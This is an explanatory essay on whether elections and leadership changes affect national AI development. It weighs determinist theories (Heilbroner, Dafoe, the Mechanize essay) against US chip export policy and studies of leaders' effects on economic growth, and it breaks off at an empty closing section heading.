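# Do Elections and Changes of Leader Alter How Nations Develop AI?

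## The question, and the changes of government that bear on it

Governments pay for some artificial intelligence (AI) research, buy AI systems for their armies and offices, and decide which chips can be imported or exported. But private companies in a few countries build most AI systems, so people disagree about how much it matters who holds office. Some expect AI to arrive at about the same time and in a similar form whoever governs. This view belongs to technological determinism, a family of theories which hold that technology develops by its own logic or under pressures nobody controls. Others think a president or ruling party can change what a country builds and how carefully it builds it.

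The recent American record is hard to interpret as evidence for either answer. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI safety order through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Spending on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, kept rising. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted a single growth curve to the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, spanning both presidencies, and found growth of 72% a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the planned 2026 spending of five technology giants at up to $828 billion.

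Biden's order required developers of the most advanced systems to share their safety test results with the government. It never limited data centres, so revoking it would be more likely to affect what companies test and disclose than how much they build. A determinist can point out that building continued after the president changed, but steady growth through an election doesn't show what companies would have spent if Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, had won.

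### Four outcomes

A country's AI trajectory is the course its AI development takes, described here by four outcomes. A leader might affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others.

*Speed* is how soon developers reach a given capability. Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. *What a Second Trump Term Means for AI Policy*, a newsletter piece by Friedland from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, places the first two developments in Trump's first term. ChatGPT came out under Biden. If leaders affect speed, these developments would have come earlier or later under different presidents, but the dates alone can't show whether that is true.

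*Place and ownership* means where AI compute (the computing power used to train and run models) is located and who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The owner and the host country can differ, since an American company can put its data centre abroad, under another country's laws.

*Use* is what people do with the systems. In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, over restrictions involving autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Franzen (2026) recounts in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the dispute became a fight over the government's power to exclude a supplier, and that a federal appeals panel sided with the Pentagon in September.

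*Safeguards* are the tests, audits, laws and company rules meant to keep AI from doing harm. On 29 September 2026 technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safeguards they run themselves, with external audits and oversight by their boards, but creates no regulator. Franzen, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the accord, which makes it harder to credit the accord to the president.

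The four outcomes can overlap. For example, a rule that requires three months of testing before release is a safeguard that also slows development.

### Announcement, execution, outcome

A leader can change something at three levels. The first is the decision announced, such as a speech or a signed order. The second is execution, or what officials then do about it, including the licences they grant, the money they pay out and the penalties they collect. The third is the outcome, a difference in the trajectory itself. Execution can lag behind the decision. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in which he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. That work takes officials months.

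Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running advanced models, provides an example at all three levels. In 2022 the United States introduced export controls, or limits on sales abroad, to keep such chips out of China. Two weeks after the 2024 election, Friedland thought Trump was unlikely to roll the controls back, partly because Trump was filling his cabinet with China hawks. In 2025, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. This was a large and surprising change at the level of announcements.

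From January 2026, American officials reviewed export applications one at a time and approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the totals in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Applicants had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000.

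Most of the chips, however, did not reach China. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology and restricted imports, and by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Some chips did get through. AsiaOne put sales at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each. Trump reversed a policy and his officials carried out the reversal, but China's import restrictions prevented most of the expected effect.

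An election can also affect AI development more directly, by changing what investors expect before officials do anything. Friedland quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said after the 2024 vote that Trump's victory "felt like a boot off the throat". Investors who felt that way may have put more money into AI, but their mood is weak evidence that they did.

### What goes into a frontier model, and what governments control

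Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and only a handful of developers build them. To train one, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers slightly after each batch until the network predicts well. Each step is simple arithmetic, but there is so much of it that developers spread the work over many thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. Nvidia designs the best-known of these chips, and the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips need electricity both to run and to stay cool. The largest sites draw as much as a city, and a company with plenty of chips may still have to wait for a grid connection. Developers also need researchers and engineers who know how to keep a training run of that size from going wrong. Fairly few people can do this,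 and many of them moved country for the work. Chips, electricity and staff all cost money. Friedland puts private AI investment in 2023 at $95 billion worldwide, including $67 billion in the United States.

Governments have more control over chips than over any other part of AI development, because few companies can make them and they usually have to cross a border. In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, a register of firms that American companies may not supply without a licence. A year later it added SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, and ruled out further licences for the equipment that makes more advanced chips, according to a 2024 account by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Biden's administration tightened the controls sharply in October 2022. It also tried to increase domestic production through that year's CHIPS and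 Science Act, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, including $6.6 billion to TSMC for plants in Arizona. But no American president controls the whole supply chain, because Dutch and Japanese companies hold some of its chokepoints. Brookings warned that the controls work only as long as the Netherlands and Japan comply.

Governments have less control over the other inputs. Officials can speed up or delay permits for power plants, transmission lines and data centres, and faster permitting was one aim of the AI Action Plan that Trump's administration published in July 2025. Visa rules and research grants affect where scientists work. Capital is harder to direct, but Biden ordered screening of American investment in sensitive technologies abroad, and the first Trump administration brought antitrust cases against Google and Facebook.

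A government can also act on the finished model. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents wide powers over industry, to compel companies to share their test results. Governments are also large customers, which gave the Pentagon leverage in its dispute with Anthropic.

### The changes of government

The cases that bear on the question come from four political systems, and they differ in how power changed hands.

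| Place | Date | Change | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 January 2017 | Donald Trump succeeds Barack Obama as president | Presidential election |
| United States | 20 January 2021 | Joe Biden succeeds Trump | Presidential election |
| United States | 20 January 2025 | Trump succeeds Biden | Presidential election |
| United States | 3 November 2026 | Democrats win the House and the Senate; Trump stays | Midterm elections |
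| United Kingdom | 25 October 2022 | Rishi Sunak succeeds Liz Truss as prime minister | Conservative Party leadership contest |
| United Kingdom | 5 July 2024 | Keir Starmer succeeds Sunak | General election |
| United Kingdom | 20 July 2026 | Andy Burnham succeeds Starmer | Labour Party leadership contest |
| European Union | 6–9 June 2024 | Voters elect a new European Parliament | European elections |
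| European Union | 1 December 2024 | A new European Commission takes office; Ursula von der Leyen stays as its president | Nomination by governments, vote in Parliament |
| China | 15 November 2012 | Xi Jinping succeeds Hu Jintao as Communist Party leader, and as state president in March 2013 | Party congress |
| China | 11 March 2023 | Li Qiang succeeds Li Keqiang as premier | Vote of the National People's Congress |

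Elections account for only some of these changes of government. Andy Burnham is the seventh British prime minister in a decade, according to The Irish Times' *After decade of chaos, UK's ruling Labour Party gambles on Andy Burnham* (2026). *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (Frayer, 2026) describes the handover at Buckingham Palace, which took place without a general election. Labour already had a large majority in parliament, so its new leader became prime minister automatically (DW, 2026).

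The American midterms, by contrast, were a national vote that did not change the president. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so the Democrats have not yet used their new seats.

### A strong claim and a moderate one

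Strong determinism about AI is the claim that none of the four outcomes depends on who governs. Moderate determinism is the claim that who governs does not affect the speed of development, but may affect where AI is developed and who owns it, how it is used, and what safeguards apply.

One well-documented case of a leader changing how a country uses AI, or what safeguards it has, is enough to refute the strong claim, unless its defender can show that the change soon faded or that someone else offset it. Such a case does not count against the moderate claim, which a critic can refute only by showing that some leader made AI arrive earlier or later than it otherwise would have. The data-centre figures concern speed, so at most they support the part that the two claims share.

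Both claims also depend on which leaders are compared. If the comparison covers only people with a realistic chance of office, speed may look independent of politics simply because all of them wanted the data centres built. That would tell us little about what a president determined to stop construction could do. A determinist who believes in pressures nobody controls needs the claim to hold for that president too, or needs to explain why no such person could win.

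The moderate claim has its own weakness, because place and speed are connected. If several hundred thousand H200s had reached Chinese data centres in 2026, Chinese developers would probably have moved faster, partly because of an American president's decision. The claim that speed does not depend on who governs is fairly easy to defend for the world's leading edge, wherever that is, but much harder to defend for any particular country.

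## The case that it does not matter who governs

Few people argue directly that presidents and prime ministers have no effect on AI. Those who hold this view usually reach it from a broader one about technology and history, which is much older than AI. The broader view has several versions, some of which allow for considerable political influence.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you one with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner examined two claims behind this remark. One is that technologies arrive in a fixed order, and the other is that each imposes a particular way of organising work, and through it a particular kind of society.

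Heilbroner believed that technologies develop in a fixed order, so that nobody could reach the age of the hydroelectric plant without first mastering the steam-mill. He pointed out that separate inventors often hit on the same thing at about the same time, that most advances are small steps beyond what already exists, and that scientists can say roughly what will be possible decades ahead. He explained the order by what people know and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria designed a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained an expensive toy. Even in the eighteenth century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder, and steam could not power an industry until metalworkers learned to cast large iron cylinders accurately. Similarly, nobody could have built a large language model in 1990, because no factory could make the chips.

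Heilbroner thought this made a fixed order plausible but didn't prove it. He was even more cautious about how technology shapes society. A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive at set hours and managers to supervise them, but the Soviet Union used much the same factory machinery as capitalist countries. He concluded that computers would give us technicians and bureaucrats, but that nobody could say whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge, which leaves open most of what people vote about.

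Marx's example has another problem. Work by the historian Marc Bloch, cited by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because they could collect dues more easily at a central water-mill. If so, the people in power chose the mill that suited them.

Heilbroner also accepted that governments affect where a technology takes hold. French and then English manufacturers tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the system failed in both countries for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, mainly because the government supported it and labour was expensive. He thought determinism described only one period of history, in which markets had set off rapid technical change while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". On this account, governments don't control technology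 because they haven't built the means to do so, though they could.

Later historians sorted such theories into hard and soft. *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays edited by Smith and Leo Marx (1994), reprinted Heilbroner's article and reopened the dispute. As Conley summarises the editors' distinction in *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*, hard determinists locate the power to change society in technology itself, while soft determinists place technology within a social, economic, political and cultural setting. Heilbroner called his own view soft. In his review of the collection, Brian Martin set Heilbroner apart from most of the other contributors because they cared more about the accidents and conflicts in each technology's history.

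Leo Marx objected even to the way determinists write. In a passage reproduced by The New Atlantis, he cited the common statement that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern farming and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. He argued that making the machine the subject of the sentence draws attention away from the economic and political relations that drove those workers out.

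The labels "hard" and "soft" describe what a determinist thinks causes change. The strong and moderate claims about AI concern how many of the four outcomes (speed, place and ownership, use, safeguards) are independent of who governs. A soft determinist could therefore accept the strong claim, the moderate claim, or neither.

### Systems that become hard to change

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, wanted to explain why people can shape a technology early on and then struggle to change it. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared how Berlin, Chicago and London electrified. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he thought the technology's course depended on social pressures as well as on what the science allowed.

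All three cities could buy similar generators and lamps. In Chicago, one company built a single large system. In London, where local authorities guarded their powers, dozens of small utilities supplied current at different voltages and frequencies. Hughes put "The Primacy of Politics" in the title of his London chapter. *Technological inevitability* (2008) notes similar differences in how the United States, Britain and France used the railway.

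Hughes calls the later stage technological momentum. Companies invest in plant, engineers train on its standards, customers buy appliances that fit the sockets, and regulators write rules around all of it. After that, anyone who wants a different system has to replace everything at once. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, gives the example at The Technium of the United States, which had fixed its standard voltages and frequencies by 1900 and has kept them since.

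Technological momentum supports the determinist's argument only for leaders who take office after a technology is well established. They can change little because earlier people, some of them politicians, settled so much. If AI follows this pattern, the governments of the 2020s have more influence over it than those of the 2040s will. How much influence they have now is uncertain. The industry is young, but companies have already committed enormous sums to data centres, which adds to its momentum.

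### The constructivist reply

Other scholars deny that technology follows a path of its own. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), used the bicycle as an example. In the 1870s the fashionable model had a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and dangerous. Many women and older men saw it as a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. These groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, so they disagreed about what would improve it.

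John Boyd Dunlop patented his air-filled tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't want comfort, and many people found the fat tyres ridiculous. When riders who used them started winning races, the tyres solved a problem that racers did care about, and the argument ended. Pinch and Bijker call this closure. The low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, which looks like the obvious winner today, took almost two decades to become the standard design. Pinch and Bijker conclude that a historian can't explain its success by saying it was better, because people first had to agree on what "better" meant.

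But the tyre also fits a determinist account. Racers adopted it because they were losing to competitors who used it. A group's decision about whether speed matters doesn't change which tyre is faster. Brey (2005) describes a more radical constructivism in which artefacts have only the powers people attribute to them. That version is hard to apply to AI chips, because a company can't make a weak processor able to train a frontier model by reinterpreting it.

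Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), argued that people can settle a political dispute by building something. His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which he said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep buses, and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers, from reaching the beaches. Later scholars doubt the story, partly because the parkways barred buses anyway. His example of a Chicago reaper factory is better. In the 1880s its owner installed moulding machines that made worse castings at higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, so he could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He scrapped the machines three years later, after the union was gone.

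Winner also thought that a few technologies demand a particular kind of politics. Any country with atomic bombs, for example, needs a strict chain of command over them, whatever its constitution. The reaper factory suggests that it matters a great deal who is in charge when a technology is designed, but with the bomb, a leader's only real choice is whether to build it.

### Dafoe and the pressure of competition

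Heilbroner proposed an order of inventions but only sketched what pushes societies along it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used "determinism" as a label for dismissing one another, and he redefined it as a matter of degree. A theory is more determinist the more it stresses technology's autonomy (its independence from what anyone wants) and its power to shape society.

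A technology can have autonomy without shaping power, or the reverse. Heilbroner's claim that technologies arrive in a fixed order is about autonomy, while Marx's remark about the hand-mill is about shaping. The atomic bomb, Winner's example, strongly shapes a society, but a government can decline to build one. Hughes argues that a system gains both as it grows. The distinction is useful for AI because a government might have no say over which capabilities arrive but still decide what the police do with them.

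Dafoe also argues that determinists and constructivists can both be right, because they study history at different scales. The jet engine, for example, looks inevitable over a century, since a British and a German engineer developed it independently in the 1930s. It doesn't look inevitable over a few years, because a German jet first flew in August 1939 and a British one only in May 1941, a long gap in wartime. Constructivists tend to study a few years of one design's history, where they find many choices, while determinists look at centuries, over which most of those choices cancel out or become too small to notice.

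Dafoe's mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, is meant to explain why so much vanishes. Societies try different combinations of technology and social organisation, and some combinations make a society richer or better armed. That society can then undersell, threaten or conquer its neighbours, who must copy it or lose markets, territory and eventually their independence. Over a long enough period, the surviving societies come to resemble one another in whatever affects their strength, even if nobody wanted that result. The historian Lynn White had written that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to go in. Dafoe's answer, given on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, is that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

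Japan's rulers, for example, restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and, with no serious military rival, let their weapons fall far behind Europe's. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade. The government that took power in 1868 abolished the samurai's privileges, conscripted an army and built railways. Many of its leaders had originally wanted to expel the foreigners they were now copying.

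The mechanism works only if rivals can do serious harm and have an advantage large enough to exploit. It also takes time. Japan went without modern weapons for generations before anyone exploited its weakness, while an American president serves four or eight years. And competition removes only arrangements that make a society weaker, so the more a safeguard weakens a country, the more exposed it is to that pressure. If two ways of governing AI leave a country equally strong, both can survive, and politics can determine which one the country adopts.

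Dafoe treats his mechanism as one case of a wider theory he calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which people produce variants and something selects among them. In the constructivist cases, social groups do the selecting. The disagreement is therefore partly an empirical one about how much of the selecting rivals do, and how quickly. Dafoe thinks people can still influence AI, but that they need an accurate picture of these pressures to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

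### "The future of AI is already written"

The boldest recent application of this argument to AI comes from Mechanize, a company founded by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who came from Epoch AI, as Fortune reported. Its launch statement, quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, promises training environments and data for "the full automation of the economy". *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that such automation will come whatever anyone decides. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these "only delay the inevitable".

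Barnett and his co-authors first claim that people discover the "tech tree" rather than design it. The phrase comes from the computer game Civilization, in which each invention unlocks others. They cite the modern process for smelting aluminium, which an American and a Frenchman discovered separately in 1886, and the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

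Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor was necessary, but much weaker evidence about governments. Both aluminium chemists worked in industrialising countries with patents, universities and buyers for cheap metal, so we can't infer from the coincidence what would have happened without those institutions. The GPT-4 example has the same limitation, and its two-year gap, though short in the history of technology, is half a presidential term.

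Their second claim is that nobody can hold back a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers got the designs out. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption as a munition, but the software spread over the internet. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to stop Protestantism in Europe as a whole. Spain and Italy did stay Catholic, however, which would have mattered to the people who lived there.

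The third claim is that AI promises gains in nearly every industry, because machines can in principle do any task, so a country that refuses it will quickly fall behind. On this view, tools that help workers will do well for a while, but companies that replace their staff will outcompete those that only equip them. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand cleaning robots for a thousand rooms. This is close to Dafoe's mechanism, but much faster. If AI produces growth at the rate predicted in the essay, rivals could overtake a cautious country within a few years, and a short term of office would do less to shield a leader's choices from competition.

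The essay supports a weaker claim than its title suggests. Barnett and his co-authors accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and they say the one real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Governments could therefore still affect how fast automation arrives, how it is used, what safeguards apply and where it is developed. The essay treats only the eventual outcome as fixed, so someone could accept its argument entirely and still care a great deal about the next election.

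### Replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago gives the fullest reply in *Technocalvinism*, where he argues that societies often fail to use technologies they could. Mesoamericans built long paved roads and put wheels on toys, but never on carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and comparable machines did not reappear until at least the fourteenth century AD. Drago too has a commercial interest in the answer, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users.

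The Aztecs' lack of carts does weaken the claim that societies with similar problems arrive at the same solutions. It weakens Dafoe's argument less, because his mechanism predicts convergence through conquest, and the Aztecs did without carts until a society with different technology conquered them.

Drago's charge that the essay is unfalsifiable is harder to answer. The essay starts with a claim about technologies in general, then narrows it to technologies with a decisive advantage. If people hold one back, a defender can say its advantage can't have been decisive. Specifying in advance which technologies qualify would solve this problem. Barnett and his co-authors do this for full automation, but they give no date, so only a very long wait could prove them wrong.

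Drago also argues that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, an idea called differential technological development. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy when it couldn't compete with coal, and production at scale then brought the price down. The Apollo programme put people on the moon decades before any market would have. For AI, Drago wants investment in tools that make workers more productive, which he thinks could improve quickly because they have so many potential customers. His case relied partly on how poor AI agents were in 2025, and that part is now much less convincing, but his point about order still holds. If a government can get a method for monitoring AI systems developed before the systems that need it, AI may reach the same end point, but the years before then could be much safer.

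In *Human agency at stake*, the LessWrong user senyakk takes a middle position. Senyakk agrees that automation is inevitable, because people always need to produce more with less, but thinks that who owns the machines, how fast they spread and who benefits are all open. This is close to moderate determinism, but it gives politics more influence because it treats the pace of deployment as open.

### Nuclear power and human cloning

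Both sides need to explain why people have held back some technologies. Barnett and his co-authors say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which several countries built despite international efforts to stop their spread.

Restrictions on nuclear power have varied widely between countries. France began a huge building programme after the oil shock of 1973 and now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Both are rich democracies in the same market, and competition has not forced either to copy the other. It is less clear that leaders made the difference. Under the same chancellor, Angela Merkel, Germany extended the life of its reactors in 2010 and reversed that decision within months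 of the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

The explanation from substitutes limits the case that it does not matter who governs, because it implies that governments have real choices wherever two options perform about equally well. Some choices about AI may fit this description, such as whether a developer lets outside auditors test a model before release. If testing delays release by a few weeks and reduces performance only a little, the tested model is a close substitute for the untested one, and the nuclear power case suggests that politics can decide. If safety means giving up much of the model's usefulness, the weapons case is the better guide.

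Even the weapons case is mixed, because governments had a large effect on who owns nuclear weapons, though nobody prevented the weapons from existing. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

Barnett and his co-authors find human cloning the most awkward case. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned person. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge, and that a single generation of restraint proves little. Their reply is reasonable, since few people wanted clones, the procedure was dangerous, and a state that bred them would have waited twenty years for the first adults.

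Democracies and dictatorships, and parties of the left and right, have mostly disapproved of cloning. This counts against the idea that people will build whatever they can, but it gives no sign that one leader would have acted differently from another. As with data centres, the plausible leaders agreed, so we can't tell what a dissenter might have done. Nuclear power is more useful for judging whether leaders matter because governments disagreed about it.

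### The argument in four premises

None of these writers makes a complete argument that it doesn't matter who governs. The version below combines claims they make separately with one from political science.

1. *Private money.* AI progress depends on private capital, chips and talent that governments do not set.
2. *Rivalry.* Competition between states pushes any government towards the same AI policy.
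3. *Institutions.* Laws, agencies, courts and legislatures blunt whatever a new leader tries to change.
4. *Offset.* Differences that leaders do make are soon reversed, or other countries and firms make up for them.

*Conclusion:* who governs makes no lasting difference to any of the four outcomes.

Each premise describes a different way a leader's attempt to change AI development can fail. A new president who wants to slow AI down may control none of the inputs that matter. If she does control one, fear of a rival may stop her from using it. If she tries anyway, a court may block her, and if she succeeds, the work may move abroad or her successor may undo the policy. The determinist argument doesn't require any one obstacle to stop every attempt, only that each attempt fails somewhere, so a critic can answer it with one attempt that got past all four.

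Heilbroner supports the private-money premise. He thought that in market economies the search for profit largely governs both the start and the spread of technical improvements, which is why technology seems to arrive from nowhere. Barnett and his co-authors also support it when they attribute the timing of GPT-4 to the supply of computing power. The premise would be doubtful if investment, chip supplies or the movement of researchers changed sharply after a government's decision but did not change in similar places without one. Drago observes that Meta reportedly had to raise a billion-dollar offer to a single researcher by half. If so few people matter that much, a government could affect AI development through its visa rules.

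The rivalry premise applies Dafoe's mechanism to a single policy, and the Mechanize essay adds the prediction that laggards will fall behind quickly. Two leaders who faced the same rival with much the same information but chose differently would be evidence against the premise, provided competition with the rival did not then force them into the same policy. Apollo is a partial example. Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing because of the Soviet Union. Dwight Eisenhower, who had been president until a few months earlier and had faced the same rival, later called anyone who would spend such sums on a moon race "nuts".

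Hughes offers some support for the premise about institutions, since regulators and utilities help make a system hard to change. The main support comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that policy becomes harder to change as more actors with differing aims have to agree to it. The premise would fail for any policy that a leader carried out despite resistance from agencies, courts or a legislature, if the policy then changed one of the four outcomes. A policy that a leader announces but never carries out is evidence for the premise.

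Barnett and his co-authors are the clearest source for the offset premise, citing smuggled machine designs and warning that others will automate if we don't. American stem-cell research shows how offsetting can work. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, but California's voters approved $3 billion for the field in 2004, and Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009. To refute the premise, a critic would need to find a difference that outlasted the leader who made it and that no other country or company offset. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have considered whether AI could make some differences permanent, which would be the extreme case.

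The institutions premise and the offset premise are also in tension. If courts and legislatures make policy hard to change, leaders will get fewer laws passed, but their successors will struggle to repeal the ones that do pass. A determinist who wants both premises has to say that institutions block new policies more than they protect old ones.

The strong claim also runs into difficulty when other countries offset one government's decisions. Suppose an American government refused permits for large data centres and companies built them in the Persian Gulf instead. AI might still arrive at the same time, in which case the government would not have changed the speed of development. But it would have changed where the data centres were built, and it might also have weakened safeguards if the host country's laws were less strict.

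## How to tell a leader's effect from a trend

A leader effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another leader in the same circumstances. Social scientists call the imagined alternative a counterfactual. Each of the four premises makes a claim about a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. For example, the claim that Trump sped up the building of data centres means that companies would have built fewer under a President Harris who faced the same markets and the same China.

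People can observe the turnover effect, which is the change that follows when one leader replaces another, but it can be a poor guide to the leader effect. A president may change a great deal by abandoning her own policy halfway through a term, even though no turnover has occurred. Another may take office during a boom and see enormous growth that she did nothing to cause.

### What looks like a leader's effect

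The most common source of confusion is a trend that was already under way. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) examined the mayors of about 70 large American cities since 1970. Differences between mayors seemed to account for 61% of the variation in job growth. But when Berry and Fowler shuffled the order of the mayors within each city, so that mayors were no longer matched to the job growth during their own terms, the figure was still 61%. Some cities grow for decades while others stagnate, so anyone who holds office for a few years in a growing city looks like a good mayor. The steady rise in spending on data centres can make presidents look good in the same way.

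An outside event can also push different leaders in the same direction. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put AI on the agenda of governments of every kind, so a policy that a president announced in 2023 may have had more to do with that release than with who was president.

The third problem is that circumstances affect who becomes leader. Coups are less likely when an economy is growing well, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession, according to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*. If a president loses re-election during a recession and the economy then recovers, as economies usually do, her successor will seem to have fixed it. Similarly, if voters who fear losing their jobs to AI elect a candidate who promises to regulate it, the same fear might have led the defeated incumbent to regulate it too. The distortion from economic growth is real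 but small. Berry and Fowler estimated that about 19% of national leaders lose or leave office in an average year, and that growth one standard deviation above normal lowers the chance in the following year by 2.4 percentage points.

### Leaders who died in office

A researcher could solve all three problems by replacing leaders at random. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked for the closest thing in the historical record, a leader's unexpected death. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash has nothing to do with the state of the economy, so if growth regularly speeds up or slows down afterwards, the change of leader is the likely cause.

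Jones and Olken collected data on the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and found 105 who had died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, because an assassin may be reacting to the same crisis that is affecting the economy. Of the remaining 77 deaths, they had usable growth figures for 57. Heart disease was the most common cause.

The study compared average growth in the five years before each leader's death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. It then tested whether the change was larger than the same country's changes at other times. The test counted changes in either direction, since some of the leaders had been good for growth and others bad. Across all 57 cases, the average change was close to zero.

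The size of the effect comes from a short calculation. Suppose a country's growth varies randomly from year to year with variance σ². An average over *T* years then has variance σ²/*T*, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/*T*. Jones and Olken squared each observed change, divided it by 2σ²/*T*, and averaged the results over all the deaths to get a number they call *J*. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1. It came out at 1.31, so the squared changes were 31% larger than chance would produce. If the quality of one leader says nothing about the quality of the next, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is

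√((*J* − 1) × σ² / *T*).

With σ at 6 percentage points and *T* at five years, this gives about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, which over a decade would make an economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been.

The statistical evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, a value of *J* this large would turn up about 6% of the time. In a second test, which ranks each change against others in the same country, that probability was under 2%. Jones and Olken also reran the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, as expected if the deaths had caused it.

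Nearly all of the effect came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats *J* was 1.62, which implies an effect of about 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. Among 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, the figure expected from chance alone. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, income shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Jones and Olken found especially strong effects among autocrats who ruled without political parties and detected none among those in systems with parties, but these groups contained only 9 and 15 leaders.

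This is the best evidence for the premise that institutions blunt a new leader's changes. But it is weaker evidence about elections than it seems, because a democratic leader who dies is usually replaced by a colleague. When Japan's prime minister Masayoshi Ohira died of a heart attack in 1980, his Liberal Democratic Party chose his successor and governed for another thirteen years. Jones and Olken point out that their method will find no effect if successive leaders are alike, even when leaders matter a great deal. Most of their democratic cases therefore don't test what happens when an election replaces a leader with an opponent.

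A president might transform the rules for AI without detectably changing the national growth rate. When Jones and Olken looked at particular policies, they found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or war.

### Later work on leaders and growth

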